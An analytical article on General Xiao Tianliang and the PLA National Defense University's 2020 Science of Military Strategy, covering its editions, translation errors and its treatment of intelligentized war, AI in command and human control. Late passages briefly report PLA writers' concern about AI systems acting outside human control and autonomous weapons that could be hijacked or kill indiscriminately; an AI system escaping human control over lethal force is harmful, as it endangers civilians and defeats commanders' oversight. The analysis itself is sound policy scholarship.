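# Xiao Tianliang and the PLA's Science of Military Strategy on Intelligentized War

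## Who is Xiao Tianliang, and what kind of book is the Science of Military Strategy?

Xiao Tianliang (肖天亮, born November 1962) is a Chinese general and a teacher of strategy. In February 2023 he became president of the National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing, which trains senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Foreign readers know him mostly as chief editor of the *Science of Military Strategy* (SMS; in Chinese 战略学, *zhanlüe xue*), a textbook for those officers. NDU published the 2020 revision that August, when Xiao was still vice president. It covers the full range of strategy, from deterrence to the reserves, and is among the first authoritative PLA teaching texts to discuss artificial intelligence.

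### A career in teaching

Xiao comes from Zaoyang in Hubei province. He enlisted in 1979, trained in anti-aircraft artillery, took a doctorate at NDU in 2000 and stayed to teach. He has worked there since, apart from a spell with the navy's South Sea Fleet, where he became deputy director of the political department in 2007. UPNM's *CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023), a short biography that Malaysia's defence university put online for an ASEAN Regional Forum meeting, also lists him as the fleet's acting deputy chief of staff but lists no command posts.

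Back in Beijing, he rose to director of the strategy department and became vice president in December 2014. On 28 March 2024, a year after Xiao took over the university, Xi Jinping promoted him to full general, the highest rank for an officer on active service. Xi did so as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces.

The publications on his CV include a general work on strategy, a monograph called *Research on War Control*, and books on the uses of armed force outside war and on China's military diplomacy since 1949. He has also written on science, technology and future strategy. War control, the deliberate management of how a war starts, develops and ends, is the subject most closely associated with Xiao, and the SMS has a chapter on it.

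Xiao has visited Georgetown University in Washington by invitation and lectured in Japan, Zambia and Tunisia. His CV also mentions the Politburo's collective study sessions of August 2014 and July 2021, but the sentence is missing its verb, so his role is unclear. Specialists lecture to the Party's top leaders at these sessions, and Xiao presumably spoke at both on military affairs. If so, this is probably better evidence of his standing than the prizes that fill the rest of the page.

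### The purge claim of January 2026

It is unclear whether Xiao still holds his post. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the CMC's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. David Tsai, a commentator who had broken that news before the ministry did, also claimed that Xi had purged Xiao and Zhong Shaojun, a former aide to Xi. Zhong had been NDU's political commissar until a successor took over in October 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) credited Tsai with a record of accurate early reports on the arrests of officials. As of 30 January, it noted, the Party had not reported any action against Xiao or Zhong.

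China Daily reported that Zhang Youxia announced the order promoting Xiao at the 2024 ceremony and that He Weidong, the other vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, presided. The Party expelled He Weidong in October 2025.

A count from the following month makes Tsai's claim more plausible but does not confirm it. In *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 101 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi had purged or potentially purged since 2022. Only 36 of these cases are official; they inferred the other 65 from absences at meetings that the officers should have attended. Their text does not mention Xiao, but 32 of the 35 officers whom Xi had promoted to three-star rank from 2020 onwards appeared to have come under investigation.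 Of the other three, one had died and two were promoted only in December 2025. Xiao was promoted in March 2024, so he should be among the 32. Lin, Hart and colleagues count 29 of those 32 as purged or potentially purged.

That conclusion is based on arithmetic rather than a report about him. Lin and colleagues also named three generals whom Xi could promote at once to rebuild the high command. Xiao was not one of them, though a university president would have been an odd choice anyway. They published on 24 February 2026, and Xiao's status after that date is unclear. His status matters fairly little for reading the 2020 text, because a purge in 2026 would not change what the university taught its students in 2020.

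### Informatization, intelligentization and the guidelines

PLA writers describe their force's modernization in stages, beginning with mechanization. The second stage, informatization (信息化, *xinxihua*; some translators write "informationization"), means building forces and fighting wars around information networks, sensors and precision weapons. Intelligentization (智能化, *zhinenghua*) is the next stage, in which AI and autonomous systems reshape weapons, command and organization.

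"Intelligentization" is broader than "military AI". In *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, a China Brief article comparing the 2017 and 2020 revisions, Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University defines it to include robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonics and big data analysis as well as AI and unmanned systems. A PLA author who calls for "intelligentized equipment" may therefore mean anything from a targeting algorithm to a drone boat, and the phrase alone doesn't imply machine learning.

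The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* still plans for "informatized local war", meaning a limited, network-centred conflict. It treats intelligentization as a trend within that kind of war.

The military strategic guidelines (军事战略方针), by contrast, are policy and amount to China's formal military strategy. The CMC sets and occasionally revises them, and uses them to direct force development, planning and deployment. It has not published them in recent years, so outsiders reconstruct them from speeches, white papers and books like this one. In the postscript to the 2020 SMS, the editors gave the setting of guidelines "for the new era" as a reason for revising the book. Wuthnow took this to mean that the guidelines were updated some time after the October 2017 Party Congress. The previous change that foreign scholars had identified dates from 2014.

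The editors gave another reason in the same postscript. They wanted the book to "better adapt to the major trend" in warfare, the shift from informatization to intelligentization.

### One title, two publishers

Two institutions have published books called *Science of Military Strategy*, and it is often unclear which one a citation refers to. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is the PLA's research academy, while NDU is a school. Each has its own series, with its own editors and text. Many English readers first encountered the AMS series through Peng and Yao's *The science of military strategy* (2005), an official translation published by the academy's own press in Beijing.

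| Date | Publisher | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | AMS | First edition |
| 1999 | NDU | First NDU edition |
| 2001 | AMS | New edition; English version by Peng and Yao in 2005 |
| 2013 | AMS | New edition, by 35 scholars under Major General Shou Xiaosong |
| April 2015 | NDU | New edition, under Xiao |
| May 2017 | NDU | Revision of 2015; 24 chapters, 442 pages |
| August 2020 | NDU | Second revision of 2015; 25 chapters, 452 pages |

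The 2013 book came from the AMS and the 2020 book from NDU, so a difference between them does not necessarily reflect a change of mind in the PLA. A proper comparison over time is between the 2020 edition and those of 2015 and 2017. It is unclear whether the AMS will produce another edition. Wuthnow reported in China Brief that PLA contacts have suggested a new division of labour, with NDU writing on strategy and the AMS on the lower levels of war.

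### What is in the 2020 book, and who wrote it

The 25 chapters fall into three parts. Part one (chapters 1 to 6) covers general theory, including what strategy is and how to judge a situation, decide, plan, carry out the plan and evaluate the result. Most of it is abstract enough to apply to any armed force. Part two (chapters 7 to 15) is about using force. It covers crises, deterrence and struggle in new domains, then the planning, operations, control and guidance of war, and finally operations other than war and the use of forces overseas. Part three (chapters 16 to 25) is about building the force. A general chapter comes first, followed by chapters on the army, navy, air force, rocket force, space forces, cyber forces, joint logistics, the People's Armed Police and the reserves. The joint logistics chapter is the only one without a counterpart in the 2017 revision; the Joint Logistic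 Support Force was created in September 2016, too late to be included.

A drafting team (通稿组) under Xiao coordinated the work. Its other members were Major General Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of NDU's National Security College, and two professors from the university's strategy research office, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team then fitted the chapters together. Wuthnow judges that the result "reads like a coherent whole", which reflects well on the editing but makes it hard to tell which contributor held which view.

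A naval specialist probably drafted the navy chapter's sentence on intelligentized ships, perhaps with a colleague, and the team may have reworded it to match the other service chapters. If the sentence carries over from the 2015 or 2017 edition, someone may have written it years earlier for readers with different concerns. Xiao is responsible for it as editor, but it is not necessarily his opinion, so "Xiao argues" is the wrong way to introduce it and "the NDU authors write" is safer.

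The better evidence for Xiao's own views is what he has said himself or published under his name alone. This includes the monographs and a 2006 lecture at the AMS, in which he ruled out using nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan and asked how China could otherwise face the world or its own grandchildren.

### How much authority a textbook has

Foreign descriptions of the SMS vary. The web page for the China Aerospace Studies Institute's English translation, *In Their Own Words*, calls it "a capstone document on PRC's current military strategy". The Institute for the Study of War counts it among "influential PLA doctrinal documents". Wuthnow gives the best description, calling the books "doctrinal teaching materials" but not doctrine "per se".

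The book deserves to be taken seriously. NDU has used earlier editions to teach commanders of senior colonel rank and above. The book probably draws on the guidelines and other closed material. The state has also endorsed the textbook, which UPNM says won first prize in both the PLA's teaching awards and the first national awards for teaching materials.

The SMS is not binding, though. The CMC gives its orders on how to fight in other documents, such as the outline for joint operations of November 2020, three months after the book appeared. Chapter 3 of the SMS explains what a set of strategic guidelines should take into account, including the balance between the main theatre and the others, without specific reference to the PLA. An officer would learn from it how to think about guidelines, but would have to look elsewhere for the guidelines themselves. The new section on manoeuvre operations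 at sea is similarly general. It deals with fighting for "important sea areas" far from home but doesn't give their locations, which a war plan would need.

The book is therefore evidence that in 2020 the university wanted its senior students to hold this view, use these terms and expect these developments. A passage that calls for an intelligentized weapon is not evidence that the PLA has one or that the CMC has paid for one.

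### The English translation and its faults

Most foreign readers read the book in a January 2022 translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a research institute of the US Air Force. The Institute for the Study of War, for example, cited this translation as its source for Xiao's editorship. CASI translated the text with its own automated engine and asks readers to send corrections. People who quote the translation tend to omit CASI's warning that "we expect there to be inconsistencies and errors".

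One of the errors in the CASI translation affects the word that readers interested in AI will be looking for. The translation often renders 军事智能化 as "military intelligence", which English readers will nearly always take to mean espionage. Chinese has separate words for two things that English calls "intelligence". *Zhineng* (智能) is mental ability, as in "artificial intelligence", while *qingbao* (情报) is information about an enemy, such as spies and reconnaissance satellites gather. 军事智能化 combines *zhineng* with the suffix *hua* (化), which works like "-ization". "Military intelligentization" is therefore a more accurate translation, and although it is awkward, readers won't mistake it for espionage.

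On page 185 of the Chinese edition, a new section on the features of informatized local wars describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization", in Wuthnow's own translation for China Brief. CASI's usual rendering would change that phrase to "rapid development of military intelligence", turning a statement about AI and autonomous weapons into one about spying. Readers would have no reason to suspect a mistake, because the altered sentence is grammatical and the claim is believable.

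Readers cannot always tell from context which meaning of "intelligence" is intended, because the book also deals with intelligence in the ordinary sense. Chapter 11 of the 2020 revision has a new section on strategic reconnaissance and early warning, which covers the collection, processing and distribution of intelligence. Searching the English file for "intelligence" will mix the two subjects, but searching only for "artificial intelligence" or "intelligentization" will miss relevant passages.

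The remedy is to go back to the Chinese term. This takes less Chinese than one might fear, since it is enough to recognize a few strings of characters:

| Chinese | Meaning | What to watch for in English |
|---|---|---|
| 智能化 | Intelligentization | May appear as "intelligence" or "intelligent" |
| 人工智能 | Artificial intelligence | The narrower term; AI proper |
| 情报 | Intelligence about an enemy | The same English word as the first row |
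| 信息化 | Informatization | Easy to confuse with plain "information" (信息) |

A reader can check a passage in the CASI file by finding the same chapter and section in the Chinese book and seeing which term was translated as "intelligence". If it is 智能化, the passage is better quoted with "intelligentization" and a note of the change. For example, the joint logistics chapter uses the phrase 无人智能化保障能力, which combines "unmanned", "intelligentized" and "support capabilities", and Wuthnow translates it that way. A careless translation could easily be "unmanned intelligence support", which a staff officer would take to mean spy drones when the phrase is about supplies.

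Comparing translations helps where more than one exists. CSIS has published its own English version of chapter 8, the deterrence chapter, and Wuthnow's article gives the Chinese for all 25 chapter titles and many key phrases. For example, chapter 12 is "War Control" in his list, but the Chinese, 战局控制, is closer to "controlling the war situation", which suggests managing a war already under way more than preventing one.

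A reader without the Chinese text can use a rougher test. "Intelligence" more likely means "intelligentization" when it stands next to "mechanization" or "informatization", or describes a weapon or a stage of development. When it refers to something that people collect, process or pass on, it probably has its ordinary meaning. This test isn't reliable enough for a passage that matters to an argument.

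## What does the 2020 edition say about intelligentized war?

The 2020 edition discusses intelligentization in several places. Chapter 9 has a section on AI, chapters 10 and 13 discuss the kind of war officers should plan for, and the chapters on building the force make intelligentization a requirement for new equipment.

### The section on AI

Section 6 (pages 174 to 180) is part of chapter 9, "Military Struggle in New Domains". In PLA usage, "struggle" includes peacetime competition and deterrence as well as fighting. The NDU authors therefore treat AI as something states already compete over, even in peacetime.

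The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* first describes AI as part of a social revolution that extends beyond the armed forces. This follows a long-standing argument among Marxist military writers that how a society produces things shapes how it fights. On that premise, the PLA could not choose to skip AI as it might skip a single weapons programme.

The 2020 edition then calls unmanned systems an indispensable force, citing figures for American, Israeli and Russian drones. Most military drones of the 2010s had a human pilot at a remote station, so counting them shows how far armed forces had taken crews out of aircraft, but not how much they had left to software. The PLA's idea of intelligentization is broad enough to include these drones, though.

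The section then moves from weapons to war as a whole. It says new weapons are "gestating" a new form of war, in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation. In PLA theory, a "form of war" is the general character of fighting in an era, and informatized war is one example. "Gestating" implies that the next form is developing but has not yet arrived.

### The third offset strategy

The *Science of Military Strategy* then discusses competition between the great powers, particularly the American "third offset strategy". In US defence planning, an offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it developed precision weapons and stealth aircraft for much the same purpose.

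Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset in November 2014. It was meant to offset recent Chinese and Russian military advances, according to a history by RAND (2021), an American research organization. Its leading advocate was Hagel's deputy, Robert Work. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work explained the underlying hypothesis that AI and autonomous systems would lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". Collaboration here means machines helping people make decisions, and combat teaming means crewed and uncrewed systems fighting together. Work presented the strategy as a way to deter a war as well as win one.

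A Chinese textbook would naturally cover this, since China was one of the two countries the strategy was meant to offset. The strategy also had a weakness that mattered to Chinese readers. An offset is useful only until the other side can match it, and it was far from obvious that the United States would have a lasting lead in AI.

The section ends with five lines of guidance for China, starting with top-level planning and finishing with the aim of moving from follower to leader. In setting that aim, the authors acknowledged that China was behind. A Taiwanese study of China's military intelligentization, *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* (2024), found that it was still behind and could not overcome the American lead in military AI in the short term, partly because of US restrictions on technology.

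### The war that officers should plan for

Chapter 10, on war planning, still deals with informatized local war. On pages 181 to 187, the chapter lists six characteristics of such wars, and the last is the growth of intelligent features. Its position may mean little, because textbook lists are not always in order of importance. The wording is better evidence that the chapter presents these as new features of informatized war. Wuthnow's translation in China Brief reads, "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent".

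According to Chapter 13 of the 2020 edition, which covers how to fight, the "basic operational form" has shifted from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations" (pages 264 to 267). PLA theorists use "basic operational form" to mean the dominant way of fighting in a period, which the force may have to adapt to.

In joint operations, several services fight together. Multi-domain joint operations are an "advanced stage" of this, with close coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. They also extend to the "cognitive domain", meaning what people perceive, believe and decide. An attack on a group of ships, for instance, might combine missiles from aircraft and submarines with satellite tracking, jamming of the ships' radars, a cyberattack on their supply network and propaganda aimed at the public in their home country.

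AI could help coordinate operations on that scale, but the concept does not depend on it, because a force could fight in all of these domains with human staffs and ordinary software. The authors' label for the basic operational form refers to the number of domains and does not mention intelligentization. If they had thought intelligentized war was already here, the basic operational form would have been a natural place to say so.

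### Foundation, lead and direction

Chapter 16, which opens the part on building the force, describes mechanization as the foundation of the PLA's modernization, informatization as the lead, and intelligentization as the direction (page 342).

An uncrewed patrol boat illustrates the idea. Its hull and engine must be sound, which is mechanization, and it needs sensors and a data link to the rest of the fleet, which is informatization. Software that lets it navigate and pick out targets by itself would be intelligentization, but this would be of little use on a boat that breaks down or has no sensors. The formula therefore doesn't justify neglecting engines and radios in favour of AI. Under it, informatization guides present work and intelligentization is the goal.

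These three stages nominally follow one another, but the PLA is pursuing them together. The Taiwanese study describes an "integrated development" of all three that was still under way in December 2024. It also suggests that the PLA can make up for gaps in AI by concentrating on particular areas of operations, or by using existing equipment together in new tactics.

Most of the service chapters now include intelligentization among the capabilities the force needs to develop. In the navy chapter, for example, the section on modernizing equipment calls for progress in research and development on a range of "intelligentized equipment" (page 367).

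### What changed between 2017 and 2020

The AI section in chapter 9 dates from the May 2017 revision. The editors made most of their 2020 changes on intelligentization in other sections.

| Part of the book | 2017 revision | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 9, section on AI | Included | Kept |
| Chapter 10, characteristics of informatized local war | No such section | New section, with growing intelligent features as the sixth characteristic |
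| Chapter 10, wartime political work | No such section | New section, which pairs informatized and intelligentized war |
| Chapter 13, basic operational form | Integrated joint operations | Multi-domain integrated joint operations |
| Chapter 18, navy equipment | Mechanized and informatized systems | Rewritten to call for intelligentized equipment |
| Warning against "technology traps" | Included | Deleted |
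| Postscript | – | Gives the shift towards intelligentization as a reason for revising the book |

Xi called for faster development of military intelligentization in his report to the Party Congress in October 2017, five months after the 2017 revision came out, so NDU was already teaching officers about AI before he gave that instruction. The 2020 revision was the university's first chance to put the theme into the rest of the book, and Xi's speech is probably one reason so many chapters now mention it.

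The AI section is also dated. RAND's history of the third offset ends in 2018, so students reading the new edition in August 2020 were learning about an American initiative that had largely ended.

The deletion of the 2017 edition's warning against "technology traps" hyped by strong powers is harder to interpret. In such a trap, a leading country exaggerates a technology's promise so that its rivals waste money trying to keep up. According to some accounts, Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme of the 1980s, had this effect on the Soviet Union. A suspicious reader in Beijing could easily have seen the third offset as another such trap. Without the warning, the 2020 edition has one less argument for caution about following the American lead in AI. But the editors may still have worried about traps and cut the sentence because it fit poorly with Xi's call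 for speed.

### Present, emerging or future?

Intelligentized war, as the 2020 edition presents it, is best described as "emerging." In the postscript, the editors cite a "major trend" towards intelligentization (page 452), a shift that has begun but is not complete. This fits both the term "gestating" in chapter 9 and the increasingly visible features in chapter 10.

The main evidence that the 2020 edition treats intelligentized war as having already arrived is its new section on wartime political work, but chapter 10 should carry more weight because it addresses that question directly. Political work is the Communist Party's effort to keep the troops loyal and motivated and to weaken the enemy's resolve. The section states that enemy psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections have become "increasingly intense" under conditions of "informationized and intelligentized" wars.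 Read literally, this means both kinds of war already exist. But the passage is about loyalty and propaganda, and it proposes a "new model" that joins political work to information and network operations, with more active use of social media such as WeChat and Weibo. None of this requires autonomous weapons, so "informationized and intelligentized" looks more like a stock phrase for modern conditions than a judgement that the form of war has changed.

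Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes further and reads the book as making intelligentized war the "dominant paradigm of future conflict". Calling it a paradigm of future conflict is defensible, but "dominant" is hard to reconcile with the book's chapter on war planning, which is still about informatized local war.

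## What does the book say about AI in command, human control and risk?

The NDU authors were still planning for informatized local war, so their account of command is more about information in general than about AI. They expect better information to give commanders more control over a war. They do not say who must approve an attack by an autonomous weapon, or what part AI may play in nuclear command.

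### The theory of control

The theory appears in chapter 10, in the new section on the features of informatized local wars. On page 184, *Science of Military Strategy* argues that war has become more controllable because better information lets commanders steer its timing, targets and tempo.

The reasoning is that modern surveillance, networks and precision missiles give a commander more choice about how much force to use and when to stop. Suppose a commander wants to close an enemy air base for two days. Satellites and drones find the runways and fuel tanks, a network carries the pictures to headquarters, and precision missiles hit those targets and little else. New pictures show whether the base is out of action, so the commander can decide whether to strike again. In the 1940s, the same job might have taken hundreds of bombers, which could have missed the runways and burned down the nearby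 town.

AI would help most in the middle of this process, where someone has to turn many images and signals into a decision. A 2018 Chinese assessment by Qiao and colleagues found that the PLA had too few AI tools to process the information its reconnaissance systems already collected. Adding satellites would do little to improve control if headquarters could not process the extra data. The theory on page 184 therefore describes what a well-equipped force could do, and the PLA of 2020 was probably some way short of that.

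The theory may not be Xiao's own. He wrote a monograph on war control, but UPNM gives only its title, which doesn't show whether he thought technology made wars easier to control. The passage on page 184 is in the chapter on war planning, not the one on war control, and other specialists may have drafted it. At most, Xiao's long interest in the subject may help to explain why control is prominent in a book he edited.

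### Can a faster war be easier to control?

The Science of Military Strategy says on page 186 that the pace of war is quickening. This is awkward for its theory, because control takes time as well as information. If a staff needs twenty minutes to find out whether a radar contact is an airliner, and a missile from that direction would arrive in ten, the commander must either act without the answer or leave the decision to software.

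The authors could reply that information is speeding up too, so a commander with good sensors and fast networks would still keep ahead of events. That is a reasonable answer for one side, but it can't be true of both at once, because each would be trying to act before the other understood what was going on.

"Control" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a commander's own forces follow orders, or that the war stays within the limits the commander intended. Information and speed clearly help a commander direct forces, but keeping the war limited depends on how the enemy reacts. Satellite data is much more useful for finding ships than for judging what a foreign leader will regard as intolerable, so the strike on the air base could start a much larger war even if it went exactly to plan.

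Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, two analysts who reviewed the 2020 edition, see a related risk in using attacks on an opponent's information systems as a deterrent. One reason to agree with them is that an intrusion meant as a warning can look the same as preparation for an assault. If it disables the opponent's radars or communications, the opponent also loses what it might have used to see that no further attack was coming. If the aim is to keep a war small, the theory of control requires both sides to have good information, and these attacks deprive one side of it.

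I would not conclude that the theory is wrong.

Precise weapons and good reconnaissance allow limited attacks that were once impossible, but the theory is a much weaker guide to escalation, which also depends on what the opponent does.

### Who decides to kill?

If commanders have less time, it matters which decisions they may hand to a machine. The 2020 edition contains no rule for autonomous weapons that settles this. Such a rule would have to specify whether a person must approve each target or an officer may approve a type of target, such as air-defence radars, within a given area for the next six hours, and whether someone must be able to call the weapon back.

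The gap on nuclear command is just as important. A nuclear force could use AI to sift early-warning data or suggest responses without letting it launch a missile. A person would still make the final decision, but would base it on the software's output. If the software misidentified a satellite launch as an attack, human control over the launch order would offer less protection than it seems to.

Because of these omissions, the book is not evidence either that the PLA requires human approval or that it has dispensed with it. The PLA may still have rules on this. As Wuthnow pointed out in China Brief, the textbooks are not doctrine, and armed forces usually keep their rules on releasing weapons secret.

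In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover AI in early warning.

### Machines that always obey

In its AI section, the *Science of Military Strategy* lists unfailing execution of orders among the advantages of intelligent weapons (p. 176). Soldiers, by contrast, get tired and frightened, and sometimes run away. The PLA has an additional reason to value obedience because it is concerned with political loyalty, and propaganda cannot persuade a drone to defect.

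But the passage presents obedience as an inherent property of intelligent weapons and does not discuss the possibility that they might misbehave. A weapon can fail its commander without disobeying. If ordered to destroy armoured vehicles, it may attack a column of tractors because its software cannot tell them apart in bad light. An enemy may also feed it false signals, or break into its control link and give it orders, which it would carry out just as unfailingly.

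Even a weapon that works perfectly can cause trouble by following its orders exactly. Orders are usually incomplete, and officers rely on subordinates to fill in the rest. A pilot sent to bomb a bridge will probably turn back on seeing refugees crossing it, even if nobody mentioned them in the briefing. A machine would turn back only if it could recognize the refugees and had an instruction that made them relevant. Human soldiers can also refuse a plainly unlawful order, and a weapon valued for never refusing removes that safeguard.

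The omission is easier to excuse in a short list of advantages than in a manual for operators, but the students were senior officers who might later have to decide how far to trust such weapons.

### Rules for biology, but not for AI

The Science of Military Strategy calls for arms control and international rules in its section on biology as a new domain of military struggle (p. 174). The next section, on AI, begins on the same page, and none of its five lines of guidance for China includes such a call.

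The difference may be partly due to international law. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, has been in force since 1975, and China joined in 1984. An author writing about biology therefore had an existing treaty to support, while no comparable treaty covered AI. Different specialists may also have written the two sections, and an expert on biological weapons would naturally think of arms control.

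Chinese officials had already addressed the subject before 2020, however. In April 2018 China's delegation to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous ones. The ban would not have covered developing them, and China defined them very narrowly. The delegation's position paper that month listed the impossibility of terminating the device among their basic characteristics, so a weapon that could be switched off would apparently have fallen outside the definition.

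When they revised the book, the editors could therefore have added a line on international rules without departing from government policy. They may have thought the matter belonged to diplomats, or left an older section largely unchanged. Or they may have thought arms control conflicted with the goal of moving from follower to leader in AI, because a country trying to catch up has reason to be wary of limits that would preserve its rival's lead. The text does not show which explanation is right.

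### Other Chinese writers on people and machines

Other Chinese writers have discussed the human role more directly. Their work shows which ideas were circulating when Xiao's team revised the book, though it is not evidence of his own views.

CNA (2021), an American research organization, surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 by outlets tied to the Party, the government and the PLA. Most of the writers did not explicitly define intelligent warfare, but described it as a new and advanced stage of war, based on AI and autonomy, that combines human and machine intelligence. This description is broad enough to cover both a staff officer who uses software to compare supply routes and an operator who watches a drone choose whom to attack.

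CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that the writers expected AI to speed up every step of the "OODA loop", including collecting intelligence and making decisions. The term comes from the American air force officer John Boyd and stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle that each side in a fight repeats. A side that completes the cycle faster can act while its opponent is still responding to an earlier situation.

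Some of the writers reached conclusions that fit poorly with the textbook's theory of control. They argued that rapid strikes would increase the advantage of moving first and could make pre-emptive attacks easier. In a crisis, that would give each side a reason to fear waiting. Some also thought that cheap robots would make war more likely by reducing deaths and expense. CNA attributes these views only to "some" writers, so they may not have been common.

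Drones may make leaders readier to take risks, but they may also make the resulting incidents easier to contain. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

PLA theorists were more optimistic about what AI would do for commanders. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* explains that they believed the side that better combined human creativity with the calculating power of machines would have the decisive edge. They also expected collaboration with machines to improve the PLA's centralized decision-making immeasurably. This raises a difficulty similar to the one in the textbook. AI can give a distant headquarters a fuller picture and so encourage it to make more of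 the decisions itself. But if the fighting moves too fast for messages to travel up and down the chain of command, junior officers at the front or the weapons themselves will have to decide.

Chinese researchers also disagreed about how new intelligentized warfare was. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a "vigorous debate" over where it belongs in the history of forms of war. If it is a later stage of informatized war, existing headquarters mainly need better tools, but if it is a new form of war, the PLA may have to reconsider the role of its commanders.

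The Strategist's *China military watch*, a column from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes an article in PLA Daily, the PLA's own newspaper, as predicting that a "human–machine duality" would change war in ways "that are hard to estimate". The textbook is more confident, and says that war is becoming more controllable.

A sharper challenge came from outside the PLA. Qi (2021), an international relations scholar at Peking University, argued against the belief that AI will make war "increasingly fast, precise, clean and even moral". Qi accepted that algorithms can speed up data handling and free people for harder work such as analysis, but thought it was a mistake to put hopes for the technology before strategy. This is a useful correction to page 184, where the book moves rather quickly from the benefits of better information for the commander to a conclusion about war as a whole.

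In July 2025, a PLA Daily article on humanoid robots warned that faulty machines could kill indiscriminately, a possibility that page 176 of the book does not mention. The article called for research into the law and ethics of using such robots in war.

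## How have analysts abroad read the book, and is it evidence of an AI arms race?

Analysts abroad agree that the 2020 edition devotes more space to intelligentization than the 2017 edition did, but they disagree about how significant the change is. Joel Wuthnow (2021) found new detail but no new strategy. Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee (2022) saw growing confidence, and Peyton Mayer (2025) saw a decisive turn in doctrine. Mayer's reading matters most for the arms-race debate because Mayer also urges the United States and its allies to move faster, but it is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the text.

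### New detail or growing confidence?

Wuthnow concluded in China Brief that the 2020 edition was "not a fundamental rethinking of China's military strategy". The pattern of the changes supports this. Apart from adding a chapter on joint logistics, the editors made their heaviest changes to the part on building the force in its chapter on the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that took over the coast guard in 2018. These changes updated the book to reflect a reorganization, and editors who wanted to announce a new kind of war would probably have focused elsewhere.

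Wuthnow still took the material on AI seriously. PLA analysts had studied these technologies for years but had only just begun to address them in authoritative teaching materials. The main change was in what senior officers were expected to know.

Clay and Lee compared the 2017 and 2020 texts line by line and counted more than 1,200 edits. The count shows that Xiao's team revised closely, so someone was probably content to keep the sentences that survived. It is a much weaker guide to how important the changes were, since a reworded phrase and a reversed judgement can each count as one edit.

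Clay and Lee's best evidence of growing confidence is the deletion of the warning about technology traps. The aim of moving from follower to leader in AI is weaker evidence, because the AI section was already in the 2017 revision. If that aim was there too, the ambition was real but had not grown. They also found the discussion of intelligentization abstract, and I agree, since its advice to begin with top-level planning would suit almost any technology.

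### Mayer's decisive turn

Mayer, a doctoral student who studies military innovation, argues that the book "codifies" AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations as essential to China's strategic outlook. This reading has some support, since the editors wrote intelligentization into their postscript and most of the service chapters.

But Mayer's article does not discuss chapter 10, which is still about informatized local war. The claim could still hold, because Mayer calls intelligentized war the paradigm of *future* conflict, and an army can plan for one kind of war while expecting another. In that case, however, the "decisive doctrinal turn" is only a forecast, which is close to what Wuthnow had found four years earlier.

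Mayer's other claims are hard to check because the article cites the textbook without page numbers. Some of them rest on other sources. Mayer cites Taylor Fravel, an American scholar of Chinese strategy, for the claim that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions. The claim that China does not treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) as an ethical dilemma cites a 2024 Chinese journal article.

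Mayer also infers from the Party's leadership of the army that Chinese military AI will have to be politically reliable, perhaps through ideological filters in its training data. That is a sensible guess. But for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025, and found none specifically about developing politically reliable AI. They suggest the PLA may simply assume its systems will be reliable. If so, the textbook's language about the Party is a poor guide to how engineers will build those systems.

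Mayer is more cautious about results than the word "decisive" implies. Mayer calls the doctrine a "doctrinal bet" and does not expect it to give China an immediate edge, given American controls on advanced chips and the PLA's rigid organization.

### Inferring intent from a published text

The PLA controls what its officers publish, which complicates all three readings. A topic may be missing from the open literature because nobody has thought about it or because nobody is allowed to write about it publicly.

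Wang and colleagues found little in PLA publications about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or AI acting outside human control, although some PLA Daily articles from 2023 do mention unintended escalation and loss of human control. They could not determine why there was so little. PLA researchers may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. The same explanations could apply to the textbook's omissions on nuclear command.

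Access has since worsened. In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules restricting what people may share online about the armed forces, including exercises, weapons tests and the organization of units. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, complains that analysts increasingly have to infer Chinese strategy from "woefully outdated doctrinal texts". Morris considers the role of AI in Chinese campaign planning largely unknown.

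The 2020 textbook cannot fill that gap, because NDU covers campaigns in a separate textbook, the *Science of Campaigns*. A campaign is the level of war between strategy and tactics, such as an operation to seize an island. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest edition of that book dated from 2006, so a foreign reader who wanted to learn how Chinese officers might conduct a campaign would have had to use a book fourteen years older than Xiao's.

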